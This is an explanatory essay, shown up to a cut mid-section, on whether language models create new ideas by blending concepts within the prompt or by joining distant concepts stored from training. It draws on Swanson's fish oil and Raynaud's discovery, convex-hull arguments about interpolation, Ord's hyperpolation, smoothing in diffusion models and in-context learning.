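# Whether language models interpolate between training concepts or match distant ones when they produce new ideas

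## The two accounts and what each predicts

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a corpus of books, web pages, scientific papers and computer code. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts the next piece of text well. The weights then stay fixed and contain whatever the model learned from the corpus. People use these models to generate scientific hypotheses as well as emails and software, and sometimes the output links two ideas that no known text had linked.

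There are two broad accounts of how language models produce new ideas. In the first, interpolation within context, the model blends and slightly extends whatever the text in its context calls up. In the second, matching across the corpus, the model connects concepts that it learned from separate documents and that no document had connected. Researchers have argued for components of both, mostly in separate literatures, and someone can defend one component without accepting the rest of the account.

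### What a model stores and what it reads

A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each token takes one forward pass, a single run through the network's layers. The input is the context, which is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks a token, appends it to the context and runs the network again. So a sentence the model has just written is input to the next pass, just like the user's words. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought also becomes part of the context.

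A model keeps information in two places, which *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls parametric memory (knowledge in the weights) and activation memory (what the network computes as it reads the context). In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, activation memory consists of key and value vectors, which are lists of numbers that the network computes for each token and stores for later passes. If a user pastes an article into the prompt, the model can answer questions about it without any change to its weights, but this memory of the article doesn't carry over to a new conversation.

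At each layer, a network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. This list can be treated as a vector, or arrow, in a space of many dimensions. The usual working assumption about how networks represent concepts, such as blood viscosity, is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits its popular form to Elhage and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that networks "represent input features as directions in activation space". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the idea as a sum. If the concepts C₁ to Cₙ are active, and each has its own vector c₁ to cₙ, the internal state is h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. Under this hypothesis, the state at the word "influenza" might be the sum of vectors for disease, viruses, winter and many other concepts.

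Experiments support the view that models represent some concepts as directions in their internal activity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used dictionary learning to isolate patterns of neuron activity that recur across many contexts, matched them to concepts a person can name, and then altered them. In a public demonstration described by the newsletter Understanding AI, Anthropic added the vector for the Golden Gate Bridge to Claude's representation of every word, and the chatbot then brought up the bridge no matter what anyone asked. A direction that was only correlated with talk of the bridge should not have had that effect. However, "feature" has no settled definition, so the survey uses a broad one that covers any concept or relation researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network.

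Developers cannot simply look up how a model reached an idea. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models learn their own problem-solving strategies in training, and these are opaque to the people who built them. The paper does report two findings that bear on how models form new links between ideas. Claude 3.5 Haiku processed translations of the same simple sentences in overlapping ways, as if the languages shared some concepts. If that holds for harder material, two documents with no vocabulary in common could still activate the same internal concept, and a model would need something like that to connect them. The model also planned its rhymes, choosing candidate rhyme words before writing the line that led to them. A concept can therefore be active inside the network before any word for it appears in the context.

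### Creativity as combination, and the case of fish oil

The view that new ideas combine old ones is much older than language models. *Combinatorial Creativity* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who described ideas colliding "until pairs interlocked". In 1962 the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick tied creativity to distant associations and devised the remote associates test, which asks for a word that goes with three unrelated words. Two years later Arthur Koestler used the term bisociation for the sudden discovery that two unrelated frames of thought fit together, and applied it to jokes as well as to Kepler's laws and Darwin's natural selection. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, later distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as a cook does with known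 ingredients. Exploratory creativity finds something new within the rules of a field, and the standard machine example is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as relativity did.

Interpolation within context and matching across the corpus are both accounts of combinational creativity, which may be where language models are strongest. *CreativeBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores combination and exploration separately, found that Google's Gemini-3-Pro improved on combination while its exploration score fell slightly. Its explanation, which the scores are consistent with but do not test, is that larger models compress more text into a finite set of weights and so find deep commonalities between distant fields.

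The clearest case of published findings that nobody had yet combined comes from 1986. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, was looking into Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers constrict. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes his steps. He searched for Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. He then went through the literature on blood factors, keeping to article titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. One group of researchers had reported that fish oil (A) affects blood viscosity (B), and another that blood viscosity is involved in Raynaud's (C), but nobody had published the link from A to C.

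Swanson called this undiscovered public knowledge. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, lists other discoveries made by the same method, including a link between magnesium and migraine, and distinguishes open from closed discovery. In open discovery, the searcher starts with either A or C and has to find the other. In closed discovery, the searcher already suspects that A and C are related and looks only for the B that connects them. The same distinction applies to prompts. "What might help people with Raynaud's?" is an open question, whereas "Why might fish oil help people with Raynaud's?" already contains most of the discovery.

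A controlled trial at Albany Medical College partly supported the hypothesis. Swanson (1989) cited it in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, and the full results appeared in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Thirty-two patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. In the fish-oil group, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. The benefit appeared in primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, but not in the secondary form, which accompanies another disease. Among the primary patients, cold no longer brought on an attack in five of eleven on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil. With so few patients and p-values of 0.04 and 0.05, these results are encouraging but not conclusive. The main reason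 the abstract gives for the trial is that these fatty acids improve how blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply, and it does not mention viscosity. The trial therefore supports the link from fish oil (A) to Raynaud's (C) but does not test the intermediate link Swanson proposed.

### Why had models made so few such links?

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, concludes that new hypotheses may already be implicit in the published literature, unnoticed because no human can read all of it. A language model has been trained on far more of it than any person could read. In the August 2023 podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the host Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why models that had memorized so much had not managed to "make a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice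 that two things cause related symptoms and see a cure.

In 2026, language models proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, which changed the premise of the puzzle. The question now is how models make new links, and whether the recent discoveries are of Swanson's type at all. Earlier answers to the puzzle are still useful because each is in effect a guess about the mechanism.

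Amodei admitted he had no real answer. He said models showed ordinary creativity and drew the connections an ordinary person would. He added that biology rewards knowing many facts, and that the models knew them but were not yet quite skilled enough to put them together. Patel still reported no good answers in February 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025). That year, Abram Demski and Cole Wyeth asked readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum, whether language models had generated any novel insights. Forum users offered slight examples, such as a step in a mathematical argument or an anecdote about a model that got a chemist past an obstacle in a synthesis with an explanation nobody could find in print.

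Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* attributes language models' trouble producing new ideas to how people use them. The models' weights are frozen, so they learn nothing from their own thinking, and they compute only when prompted. People's minds wander between tasks and occasionally connect distant memories, but models have no such idle time, and nobody would think to prompt them with the most valuable pairs of concepts. Goedecke's *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* responds to the broader claim that next-token predictors can only reshuffle their training data. Goedecke argues that people also reshuffle what they have read and experienced, so reshuffling cannot be what rules out new ideas. The gap might be an engineering problem, that of getting the right combination of stored knowledge into the chain of thought.

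### Where the ingredients come from, and what happens to them

Gwern and Goedecke both assume that the ingredients of a new idea are already in the model's weights and that the difficulty is bringing them together. This combines two separate questions, whether the ingredients come from the context or the weights, and whether the model blends them or joins them through something they share.

Every answer draws on the model's weights, but the question about ingredients is whether they came from the prompt, from training material the prompt calls up directly, or from some other part of training. Suppose a user asks a model whose training data ended before 1986 what might help people with Raynaud's. A few papers mention blood viscosity alongside Raynaud's, so the prompt could call it up directly. None of those papers mention fish oil. If the model suggests fish oil anyway, it has drawn on a part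 of its training that the prompt did not call up directly. If the user had mentioned fish oil, or pasted in abstracts on both Raynaud's and fish oil, the prompt would have supplied the ingredient.

Amodei's example of ordinary creativity, a sonnet in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, is a blend, or interpolation in the informal sense. Both ingredients are in the request, the result has features of each, and nothing else has to connect them. A join needs a bridge entity to connect its two ingredients, which in Swanson's case is blood viscosity. The result of a join is a claim, which, unlike a sonnet, loses its support if either link to the bridge entity is false.

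Interpolation within context means blending concepts found in the context, whereas matching across the corpus means joining concepts stored in the weights. Mixed cases are common, including in experiments. For example, a user who pastes in two abstracts and asks for the connection is asking the model to join concepts from the context. Schapiro and colleagues trained models on triples of the form concept, relation, concept, then named two concepts in a prompt and asked for a path between them. They describe idea generation in this task as "fully in-weights, not in-context". That is true of the path, but the prompt supplies both of its ends, which makes the task closed discovery in Bekhuis's terms. To distinguish the two accounts, an experiment must establish both where the concepts come from and whether the model blends or joins them.

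A comment in *kavya's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, argues that joining is mechanically difficult, but reports no experiment. A model may learn from one document that A leads to B and from another that B leads to C. Both facts are stored in the weights, but the model can combine them only if both are active at the same time, which may never happen. Even if it does, the weights don't change, so the model has to work out the step from A to C again the next time.

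Written reasoning makes the two accounts harder to tell apart. Once a model has written "raised blood viscosity" in its chain of thought, those words are part of the context, and the model needs only one more association to reach fish oil. The concepts came from the weights, but the model connected them in the context, so each account can explain part of the result. A fair test therefore has to control both the prompt and what the model writes before its answer.

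### Two rival explanations, and the predictions

A link that looks new may support neither account, because it may already have been in the training corpus. Fish oil and Raynaud's is now the textbook example of literature-based discovery, so a current model that produces it has very probably just recalled it. For the text-mining systems of 2006, Bekhuis suggested letting the system search the literature only up to a cut-off date and checking whether it recovers a later finding. For language models, *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes making the model forget a known result and all the knowledge that directly enables it, then asking it to derive the result from the axioms and tools that remain. This test is harsher than Swanson's case requires, because it also deletes the A–B and B–C facts that the model would need to join. A model could therefore fail it and still be good at matching.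 The test also depends on complete forgetting, since with any trace of the result left, the model would be recalling it rather than rediscovering it.

The other possibility is that someone filtered many random tries. Goedecke gives the example of a random number generator attached to a program that checks for primes. The pair will turn up primes, but nobody would credit the generator with mathematical insight. If a random pairing of concepts has one chance in a thousand of passing the check, a thousand independent pairings will yield at least one success about 63 per cent of the time. Gwern proposes to do this on purpose, with a loop that samples pairs of concepts, has one model look for a connection and has another discard the dull results. Swanson's own method also involved a lot of filtering. His software, ARROWSMITH, used a list of several thousand words to screen out bridges that rested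 only on common medical vocabulary, and experts went through what was left. Filtering therefore does not disqualify a discovery, but a test needs a count of the attempts and the success rate of randomly chosen pairs that face the same check.

With those two excluded, distance should separate the accounts, provided the test measures the right distance. Schapiro and colleagues model concepts as points in a graph and score the novelty of a path as N = a·L + b·S, where L is the number of steps, S is the average surprise of the relations along the way (rarer relations count for more), and a and b are positive constants. They use this score as a stand-in for semantic distance, or how far apart two concepts are in meaning. That is reasonable for scoring novelty, but fish oil and Raynaud's are far apart in subject matter and only two steps apart in the graph, and the accounts disagree about exactly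 such pairs. A blend should get worse as the concepts move apart in meaning, while the quality of a join should depend on the number of steps and how well the model learned each one.

Deleting training documents is the other test that clearly separates the two accounts, but only if every document that states a given fact is deleted, since removing one paper seldom matters when fifty others repeat it. The table shows what each account predicts for an open question like Swanson's. In the table, co-occurrence means that two items appeared in the same training document.

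| | Interpolation within context | Matching across the corpus | Link already in the corpus | Many tries, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must both ends be in the context? | Yes, or closely tied to something that is | No, one end is enough | No, one end cues the memory | No, given enough tries |
| Does earlier co-occurrence of A and C matter? | It helps, since each then calls up the other | No, each needs only to have occurred with B | It is essential | No |
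| How does success change with distance? | It falls as A and C move apart in meaning | It falls with the number of steps and with weakly learned steps | It follows how often authors stated the link | It follows the number of tries and the quality of the check |
| What if training had left out every document on A–B? | Little change if the prompt supplies the material | The link disappears | Little change while documents on A–C remain | Little change in the guesses, though the check may suffer |

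## What interpolation means and whether it can yield anything new

People who say that a language model "only interpolates" usually mean that it fills gaps between things it has seen and cannot produce anything new. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by interpolation. The word has an exact geometric definition, under which the claim is false. It also has looser meanings, only some of which make the claim testable.

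### What Chollet and Howard have said

François Chollet created Keras, a software library for neural networks, and the ARC benchmarks, which test how AI systems cope with unfamiliar problems. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced that February, Chollet called language models "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" and said they work "via memorization and interpolation". Fitting a curve means drawing a smooth line through scattered points on a graph, and interpolation means reading off the values between those points. Chollet thought such models could be very useful for automating a known task that matches the training data, but not for adapting to novelty.

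His later statements are more about how models use what they know. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". In March 2026 he launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions. In an interview that month, Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he granted that models hold more knowledge than a person and a great many abstractions, but said they have a "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time".

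Jeremy Howard, who helped pioneer the pretraining of language models in 2018, gave a different account in a podcast interview released the same month. Howard thinks models are quite good at combining material retained from training, and that this goes surprisingly far when the material is most of what people have written. He thinks they do badly on tasks outside the distribution of their training data, meaning the range of material it covers. He compares this to a fitted curve, which is reasonable where there are data but veers off wildly beyond them. Several times a day in his own research, he sees models go from being very clever to missing basic premises.

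Howard's main example is a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into machine instructions, which Anthropic's Claude wrote in the programming language Rust. He regards it as an interpolation between existing compilers and existing Rust code. He points out that it shares a design choice with LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, that no other compiler has, and that LLVM's creator now considers the choice a mistake. The shared mistake is good evidence that the design came from LLVM, but weaker evidence of interpolation, because a programmer who had studied LLVM and adapted it carefully might have kept the mistake too.

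Chollet and Howard agree that models struggle with novelty, but they disagree about recombination, which a discovery like Swanson's depends on. A model might well make such a discovery if Howard is right, but it would probably fail if Chollet's claim about unfamiliar games also holds for facts in medical papers. Howard has also heard from mathematicians that AI solutions to Erdős problems, a famous collection of mathematical puzzles, only combine closely related ideas, although Nature reported in 2026 on one solution whose strategy surprised specialists.

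### The convex hull

In the geometric definition, every training example is a point in a space with one dimension for each number that describes it. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. The convex hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages,

x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ,

where no weight α is negative and the weights add up to 1. On a flat sheet, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If a new point lies inside the hull or on its edge, predicting something about it is interpolation. If it lies outside, it is extrapolation.

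A weighted average of photographs looks like several pictures laid over one another at different strengths, so an ordinary new photograph is unlikely to be exactly a weighted average of old ones. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new point is almost never a weighted average of the training points. The reason, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already given in an appendix, is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the inner part that reaches 95 per cent of the way to the surface holds only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, of the volume. A new point will almost certainly be near the surface, where it is unlikely to have training points on every side.

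Balestriero and colleagues also state a threshold for points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. For d = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³ points.

This formula is wrong, though the error does not hurt the argument. Balestriero and colleagues credit it to a theorem in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (Bárány and Füredi, 1988), but that theorem answers a different question. It gives the number of points one can draw before some point falls inside the hull of the others, which is close to 2^(d/2). A sample of 2^(d/2)/√d points is above the threshold in the 2021 paper, but by the 1988 theorem all of the points are still almost certainly corners of the hull, so a new point has almost no chance of landing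 inside.

It takes far more points to give a new one a fair chance of landing inside the hull. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved that with (d/2x)^(d/2) random points in the ball, the hull's expected share of the volume approaches e^(−x) as d grows. That share is also the chance that a new point lands inside. An even chance requires x to be about 0.69, which for d = 100 gives roughly 10⁹³ points, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The number needed depends heavily on the shape, however. For random corners of a cube, an older result that Bonnet and colleagues cite puts the threshold near (2/√e)^d. In 100 dimensions, about 240 million corners would be enough for their hull to start filling the cube. Real images and texts do not fill a ball or a cube evenly, so measurements on real data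 are better evidence than either formula.

Balestriero and colleagues made such measurements on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (tiny color photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They described each image by its central patch or by a shrunken copy, and gradually increased the number of pixels. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially and was negligible long before the images reached full size. They then repeated the test on the internal representation of ResNet-18, an image classifier that describes each image with 512 numbers. With ten of those numbers, chosen at random, 90 to 95 per cent of test images lay inside the hull. With thirty, only 14 per cent did for MNIST, 1 per cent for ImageNet and none for CIFAR. Using all 512 could not raise these shares, because a point that is outside the hull in some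 dimensions is still outside it when the others are added.

Image classifiers nevertheless label most such test images correctly. Under the hull definition they extrapolate nearly all the time and do it well.

These measurements are all on images, but a little arithmetic gives the same result for combinations of concepts. Suppose that the linear representation hypothesis holds, so that concept vectors add up, and that each concept has its own independent direction. Write f for fish oil, a for arteries, c for cold and r for Raynaud's. Training has produced the states f + a, c + r and c + a, but never f + r. No weighted average of the three equals f + r, since each of them includes arteries or cold and positive weights cannot cancel those out. Subtraction can:

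(f + a) + (c + r) − (c + a) = f + r

Because of the minus sign, the result lies outside the hull. Even the simplest new pairing of two familiar concepts is therefore strictly extrapolation, so "interpolation within context" must mean interpolation in a looser sense.

### The reply that the hull is in the wrong space

An obvious objection is that people who say "interpolation" don't mean averaging pixels. Under the manifold hypothesis, natural data occupy a thin, curved sheet, or manifold, inside a space with many more dimensions. Interpolation would then mean moving along the sheet. In the same way, Moscow can reasonably be said to lie between London and Tokyo on the Earth's surface, even though the straight line between them runs underground.

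Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this on classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The last layer before the decision represented each image with 128 numbers. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress those numbers to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and then reconstruct the original 128. Four to eight were enough for the classifier to do as well with the reconstructed numbers as with the originals. In that smaller space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The better classifiers needed fewer dimensions.

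Balestriero and colleagues had already addressed the argument about manifolds. They showed that even when data lie along a single curve, the number of samples needed for interpolation depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve. They also warned that reducing data to fewer dimensions can make it look as if interpolation is occurring when it isn't. Each corner of a high-dimensional cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, but when they plotted the corners in two dimensions using eight standard methods, many appeared in the middle.

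Bonnasse-Gahot's check on accuracy partly addresses this warning, because his compressed space keeps whatever the classifier uses. But his classifiers only had to choose among ten categories. The probabilities for ten categories depend on nine differences between scores, so it is not very surprising that eight numbers were enough. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and a small bottleneck may discard the details that make a hypothesis new.

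Both sides could accept all of these measurements. They disagree about where to measure, which makes the claim about interpolation much harder to test. Testing whether a new idea lies between old ones requires choosing a layer of the network, a method of compression and a number of dimensions. Depending on these choices, the share of test images inside the hull ranged from nearly none to nearly all. There is no standard choice for an essay or a scientific hypothesis, so someone who picks the space after seeing the output can reach either verdict.

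Bonnasse-Gahot found in the same data that a test image's closeness to the training images was a more useful measure. The classifier was more likely to be right about closer images, and closeness predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. This pattern was stronger in the better models. His version of the claim, which is about distance, is testable because the data could have contradicted it.

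### Leaving the space of the data

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks interpolation and extrapolation don't cover every case. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, imagines data points that all lie on one line in a plane. Interpolation estimates values between the points, and extrapolation estimates values further along the line. Ord coined the term hyperpolation for estimating values off the line. More generally, he draws the border between extrapolation and hyperpolation at the affine hull, which has the same formula as the convex hull except that the weights may be negative. The affine hull of two points is the whole line through them, and that of three points is usually a plane.

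It may seem impossible to say anything about a direction in which there are no data, but Ord gives an example. Suppose that scientists measure heights along a line and find that they follow

f(x) = cos √(x² + 400).

The 400 looks arbitrary. If it is really the square of a second coordinate, y, whose value was −20 at every measurement, the formula becomes

f(x, y) = cos √(x² + y²).

This describes a circular ripple, like the one around a pebble dropped into a pool, and the original curve is a slice through it 20 units from the center. The new formula is simpler than the old one and predicts the height everywhere on the plane. At the center it predicts a crest of height 1, although nobody measured within 20 units of that spot. The data alone don't determine this surface, and the only reason to choose the ripple is a preference for simple formulas. Replacing 400 with y instead of y² fits the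 measurements equally well but gives a different surface, and the center of the ripple could lie on either side of the line.

Ord suggests that weak hyperpolation is a large part of what limits the creativity of AI models. People sometimes move in a direction that no earlier work had explored, and his examples include Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* and non-Euclidean geometry. The best generative models of 2024 had not clearly done so. He admitted that this was hard to measure, but found it suggestive that there seemed to be no examples of such models producing new results in mathematics or science. That no longer holds, since Quanta Magazine has reported on an AI proof about the equations of fluid flow. His conclusion could still be correct, because a new proof may consist entirely of known kinds of steps. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind expressed a similar view in August 2026, saying that current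 models cannot make the intellectual "leap" to a really new idea (Imperatrice, 2026, *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »*).

In the LessWrong thread *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, one reader objected that Ord's examples all begin with a slice of some simpler shape. The reader argued that any set of points can be reasonably interpolated, and asked whether there is a nontrivial way to hyperpolate in general. The only method that always works is extrusion, which copies the curve unchanged into the new dimension, so that f(x, y) = f(x). Another participant replied that interpolation has an equally trivial general method, which holds each value constant until the next data point, and that better methods depend on what one assumes about the function. Some functions, for example, have a natural extension from ordinary numbers to complex ones. Ord allows that there may be no single best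 answer beyond extrusion unless the whole is simpler than the slice. This limits hyperpolation but doesn't make it trivial, because some of the best scientific theories meet this condition.

The definition has a more serious problem for language models. In a space of d dimensions, the affine hull of d + 1 points is the entire space unless the points all lie in a lower-dimensional flat slice. A model whose internal states consist of 10,000 numbers passes through far more than 10,001 states in training. Unless all of those states lie in such a slice, nothing the model does afterwards can count as hyperpolation. Ord suggests extending the definition to curved manifolds, so that hyperpolation means leaving the manifold. But applying that definition requires knowing where the manifold is, which is also the difficulty with Bonnasse-Gahot's reply.

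Ord's discussion of video is more helpful for understanding where new ideas come from. Some models take a photograph and generate the next few seconds of film. This is hyperpolation relative to the photograph, since a single frame has no extent in time, but it is presumably mostly interpolation and extrapolation relative to the training data, which consist of many films. The same output can thus go far beyond the prompt while staying close to what the model learned from its training data. A claim that a model "interpolates" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the points it interpolates between are in the prompt or in the training data.

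### How smoothing produces new images

In simple cases, there is now a mathematical answer to whether diffusion models, which generate images, can make something new by interpolation alone. *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (Chen, 2026), a Google Research post from July, explains the idea, and *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) gives the proofs.

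Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to images until they are unrecognizable and teaching a network to remove the noise step by step. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and follows the score function, ∇ log pₜ(x), at each step. For a noisy image x at noise level t, this function points toward images that are more probable at that level. The exact score function for a given training set is easy to write down, but a model that followed it could not produce anything new, because it would turn any starting noise into one of the training images.

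The simplest case has two training points on a line, at −1 and +1. When little noise remains, the exact score is close to (sgn(x) − x)/t, where sgn(x) is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. This score moves everything toward the training point on its side of zero, with an abrupt switch at zero. Neural networks tend not to learn such abrupt switches, partly because weight decay, a common training technique, keeps the weights small and so favors gentle slopes. Chen trained small networks on this example, and they learned a smoothed score with a much weaker pull between the two points.

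Chen then worked out where each starting position ends up. Let δ be the distance from each training point to the edge of the middle zone at the start of the calculation. A point x in the middle zone ends at x/(1 − δ), and a point outside it ends at −1 or +1. With δ = 0.5, a point that starts at 0.25 ends at 0.5, halfway between the center and the training point on the right. The exact score would have taken it to +1. Chen also proved that, at low noise levels, this smoothed function is close to the smoothest one that fits the exact score to a given accuracy. For an error tolerance of 0.0001, its roughness is within 8 per cent of the minimum.

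In more dimensions, smoothing has different effects in different directions. If the training points lie on a line, smoothing weakens the pull toward individual points along the line but hardly affects the pull toward the line itself. The model therefore produces clean images that fall between training images, whereas stopping the denoising early produces training images with some noise left on them.

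Chen also placed training points evenly around a circle. The samples fell on nearly straight lines between neighboring points and formed a polygon. With eight points, the middle of each side is about 8 per cent closer to the center than the true circle, and with 32 points about 0.5 per cent. This kind of interpolation gives new samples that are slightly wrong, and more data reduces the error. The effect also appeared for curved surfaces in 20 dimensions. These experiments prove that a system can produce things that are not in its training set by interpolation alone. They don't prove that commercial image generators work the same way, because the networks had only two or three layers and Chen calls the work "a vastly simplified setup".

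Part of this carries over to text. A language model that fitted its corpus perfectly would also only copy it. Given an opening that occurs in just one document, it would assign a probability of 1 to each successive token of that document and reproduce the rest. To write anything new, a model has to treat similar contexts alike, which is a form of smoothing.

Chen's proof does not apply to language models because it concerns a score function on a continuous space, where there is always a point halfway between two others. A language model's activations are continuous, but its output is a series of separate tokens, and there is no token halfway between "fish" and "oil". A small change can also matter more in text than in a picture, since adding "not" reverses a claim, while changing one pixel slightly makes almost no difference to an image.

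A hypothesis also has to be true, whereas an image between two pictures of cats only has to look like a cat. For example, aspirin relieves headaches and warfarin prevents blood clots. Swapping the drugs gives two new statements, that aspirin prevents blood clots and that warfarin relieves headaches. Both read equally well as medical prose, but only the one about aspirin is true. Smoothing may explain how a model produces such sentences, but not how it could distinguish the true ones from the false ones. It also doesn't explain connections between distant subjects, since the samples on Chen's circle fell between neighboring points, never between points on opposite sides.

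### Which versions of the claim can be tested

Direct measurements show that the strict version of the claim, that models stay inside the convex hull of their training data, is false for image classifiers. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, it is also false for new pairs of concepts in a language model. Chen's result shows that interpolating does not prevent a model from producing something new.

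A third version, that a model cannot do anything that was absent from its training text, also fails. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained language models only on text from before 1931. They then prompted the models with a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved some of the problems. Their corpus cannot have contained Python or anything else about digital computers. A defender of interpolation could reply that the models interpolated between the programs in the prompt, and that with 100 attempts some successes could be luck. That reply is fair, but it changes the claim from one about the corpus to one about the prompt. It could be tested by removing the example programs, in which case the models should solve almost nothing.

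The claim that models fail outside the training distribution is untestable if people decide whether a task was inside it by whether the model succeeded. Counting any recombination of existing text as inside the distribution makes the claim even harder to test, because almost any sentence recombines things that somebody has written. Howard's account risks becoming untestable when he infers from a model's sudden stupidity that it has left its training data. He also makes a more specific prediction, that a model asked for a truly new design will return one that resembles an existing design only on the surface. Engineers could test this by agreeing beforehand on which designs are new and judging the results without knowing whether a person or a model produced them.

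Two versions of the interpolation claim make clear predictions. Bonnasse-Gahot predicts that performance falls with distance from the training examples. He confirmed this for small image classifiers, but applying it to language models requires choosing a measure of distance in advance. Chollet predicts that models fail when they must combine familiar patterns to understand an unfamiliar situation. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 would refute this only if the system had neither relied on brute force nor trained on millions of games, because Chollet makes an exception for such systems.

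If the difficulty comes from distance, a model should do worse with a pair like fish oil and Raynaud's than with two topics from the same field. If it comes from recombination itself, the model should struggle with both kinds of pair whenever nobody has made the connection before. A model that reliably connected distant facts would count against both predictions, but not against Howard, who never denied that models can recombine what they know.

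## How a prompt selects and blends what a model has learned

Interpolation within context assumes that a prompt calls up only part of what a model has stored. Researchers have studied this most closely through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", for example, both answers given are one too high, so the answer that fits is 12. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026) reports that answer from the base version of Llama 3 70B, which was trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions.

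### Inference over tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model learns from examples in a prompt by inferring what kind of document the text comes from. Short biographies, for example, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that identifies a text as a biography can predict its next words better. A prompt might list "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and end with "Marie Curie was". Few real documents look like this, but the biography pattern explains the prompt better than most other patterns do, and GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability.

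With "task" standing for whatever kind of document or job the model infers, the proposal is

p(output | context) = Σ p(output | task, context) × p(task | context),

where the sum runs over all the tasks the model learned in training. The first factor is the probability of the output if the task were known, and the second is the weight that the context gives to that task. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, use this formula for large language models while calling it an over-simplification.

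The weights follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose that two tasks are equally likely at first, and that each example in the prompt has probability 0.8 under task A and 0.2 under task B. After three examples, the weight of task A is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 = 0.985.

Each further example multiplies the odds by four, so a short prompt can rule out task B almost completely. Examples that fit both tasks equally well don't change the weights. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, describe a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris. The rule could be "capital" or "largest city", so the answer for the United States could be Washington or New York. They also asked Qwen3-30B to name the sport associated with a country. It was right 56 per cent of the time when given eight examples of distinctive national sports, but only 16 per cent when given eight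 examples that several rules could explain.

This formula mixes probabilities rather than content. Xiong and colleagues wrote prompts that shuffled together sums answered in digits, English, French and Spanish, with 20 examples of each, and then asked for 91 + 83. Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B generally spread their probability over more than one of the correct answers, though not evenly (Llama preferred digits). But once the software has picked the start of the French answer, that token counts as more evidence for French, so the model will most likely finish in French instead of mixing the four answers.

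If the training data contained no sonnets in the style of Cormac McCarthy, a sum over known kinds of document gives no weight to such a real blend. Xie and colleagues suggested that a model might learn form and content as separate parts of a concept, and could then combine a form and content that had never occurred together. They didn't test the idea, but some version of it has to be true, since models write such sonnets easily.

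### When small networks blended known tasks

Nobody can list the tasks in a commercial model's training data, so researchers tested the theory by training small networks on artificial data in which they had chosen every task.

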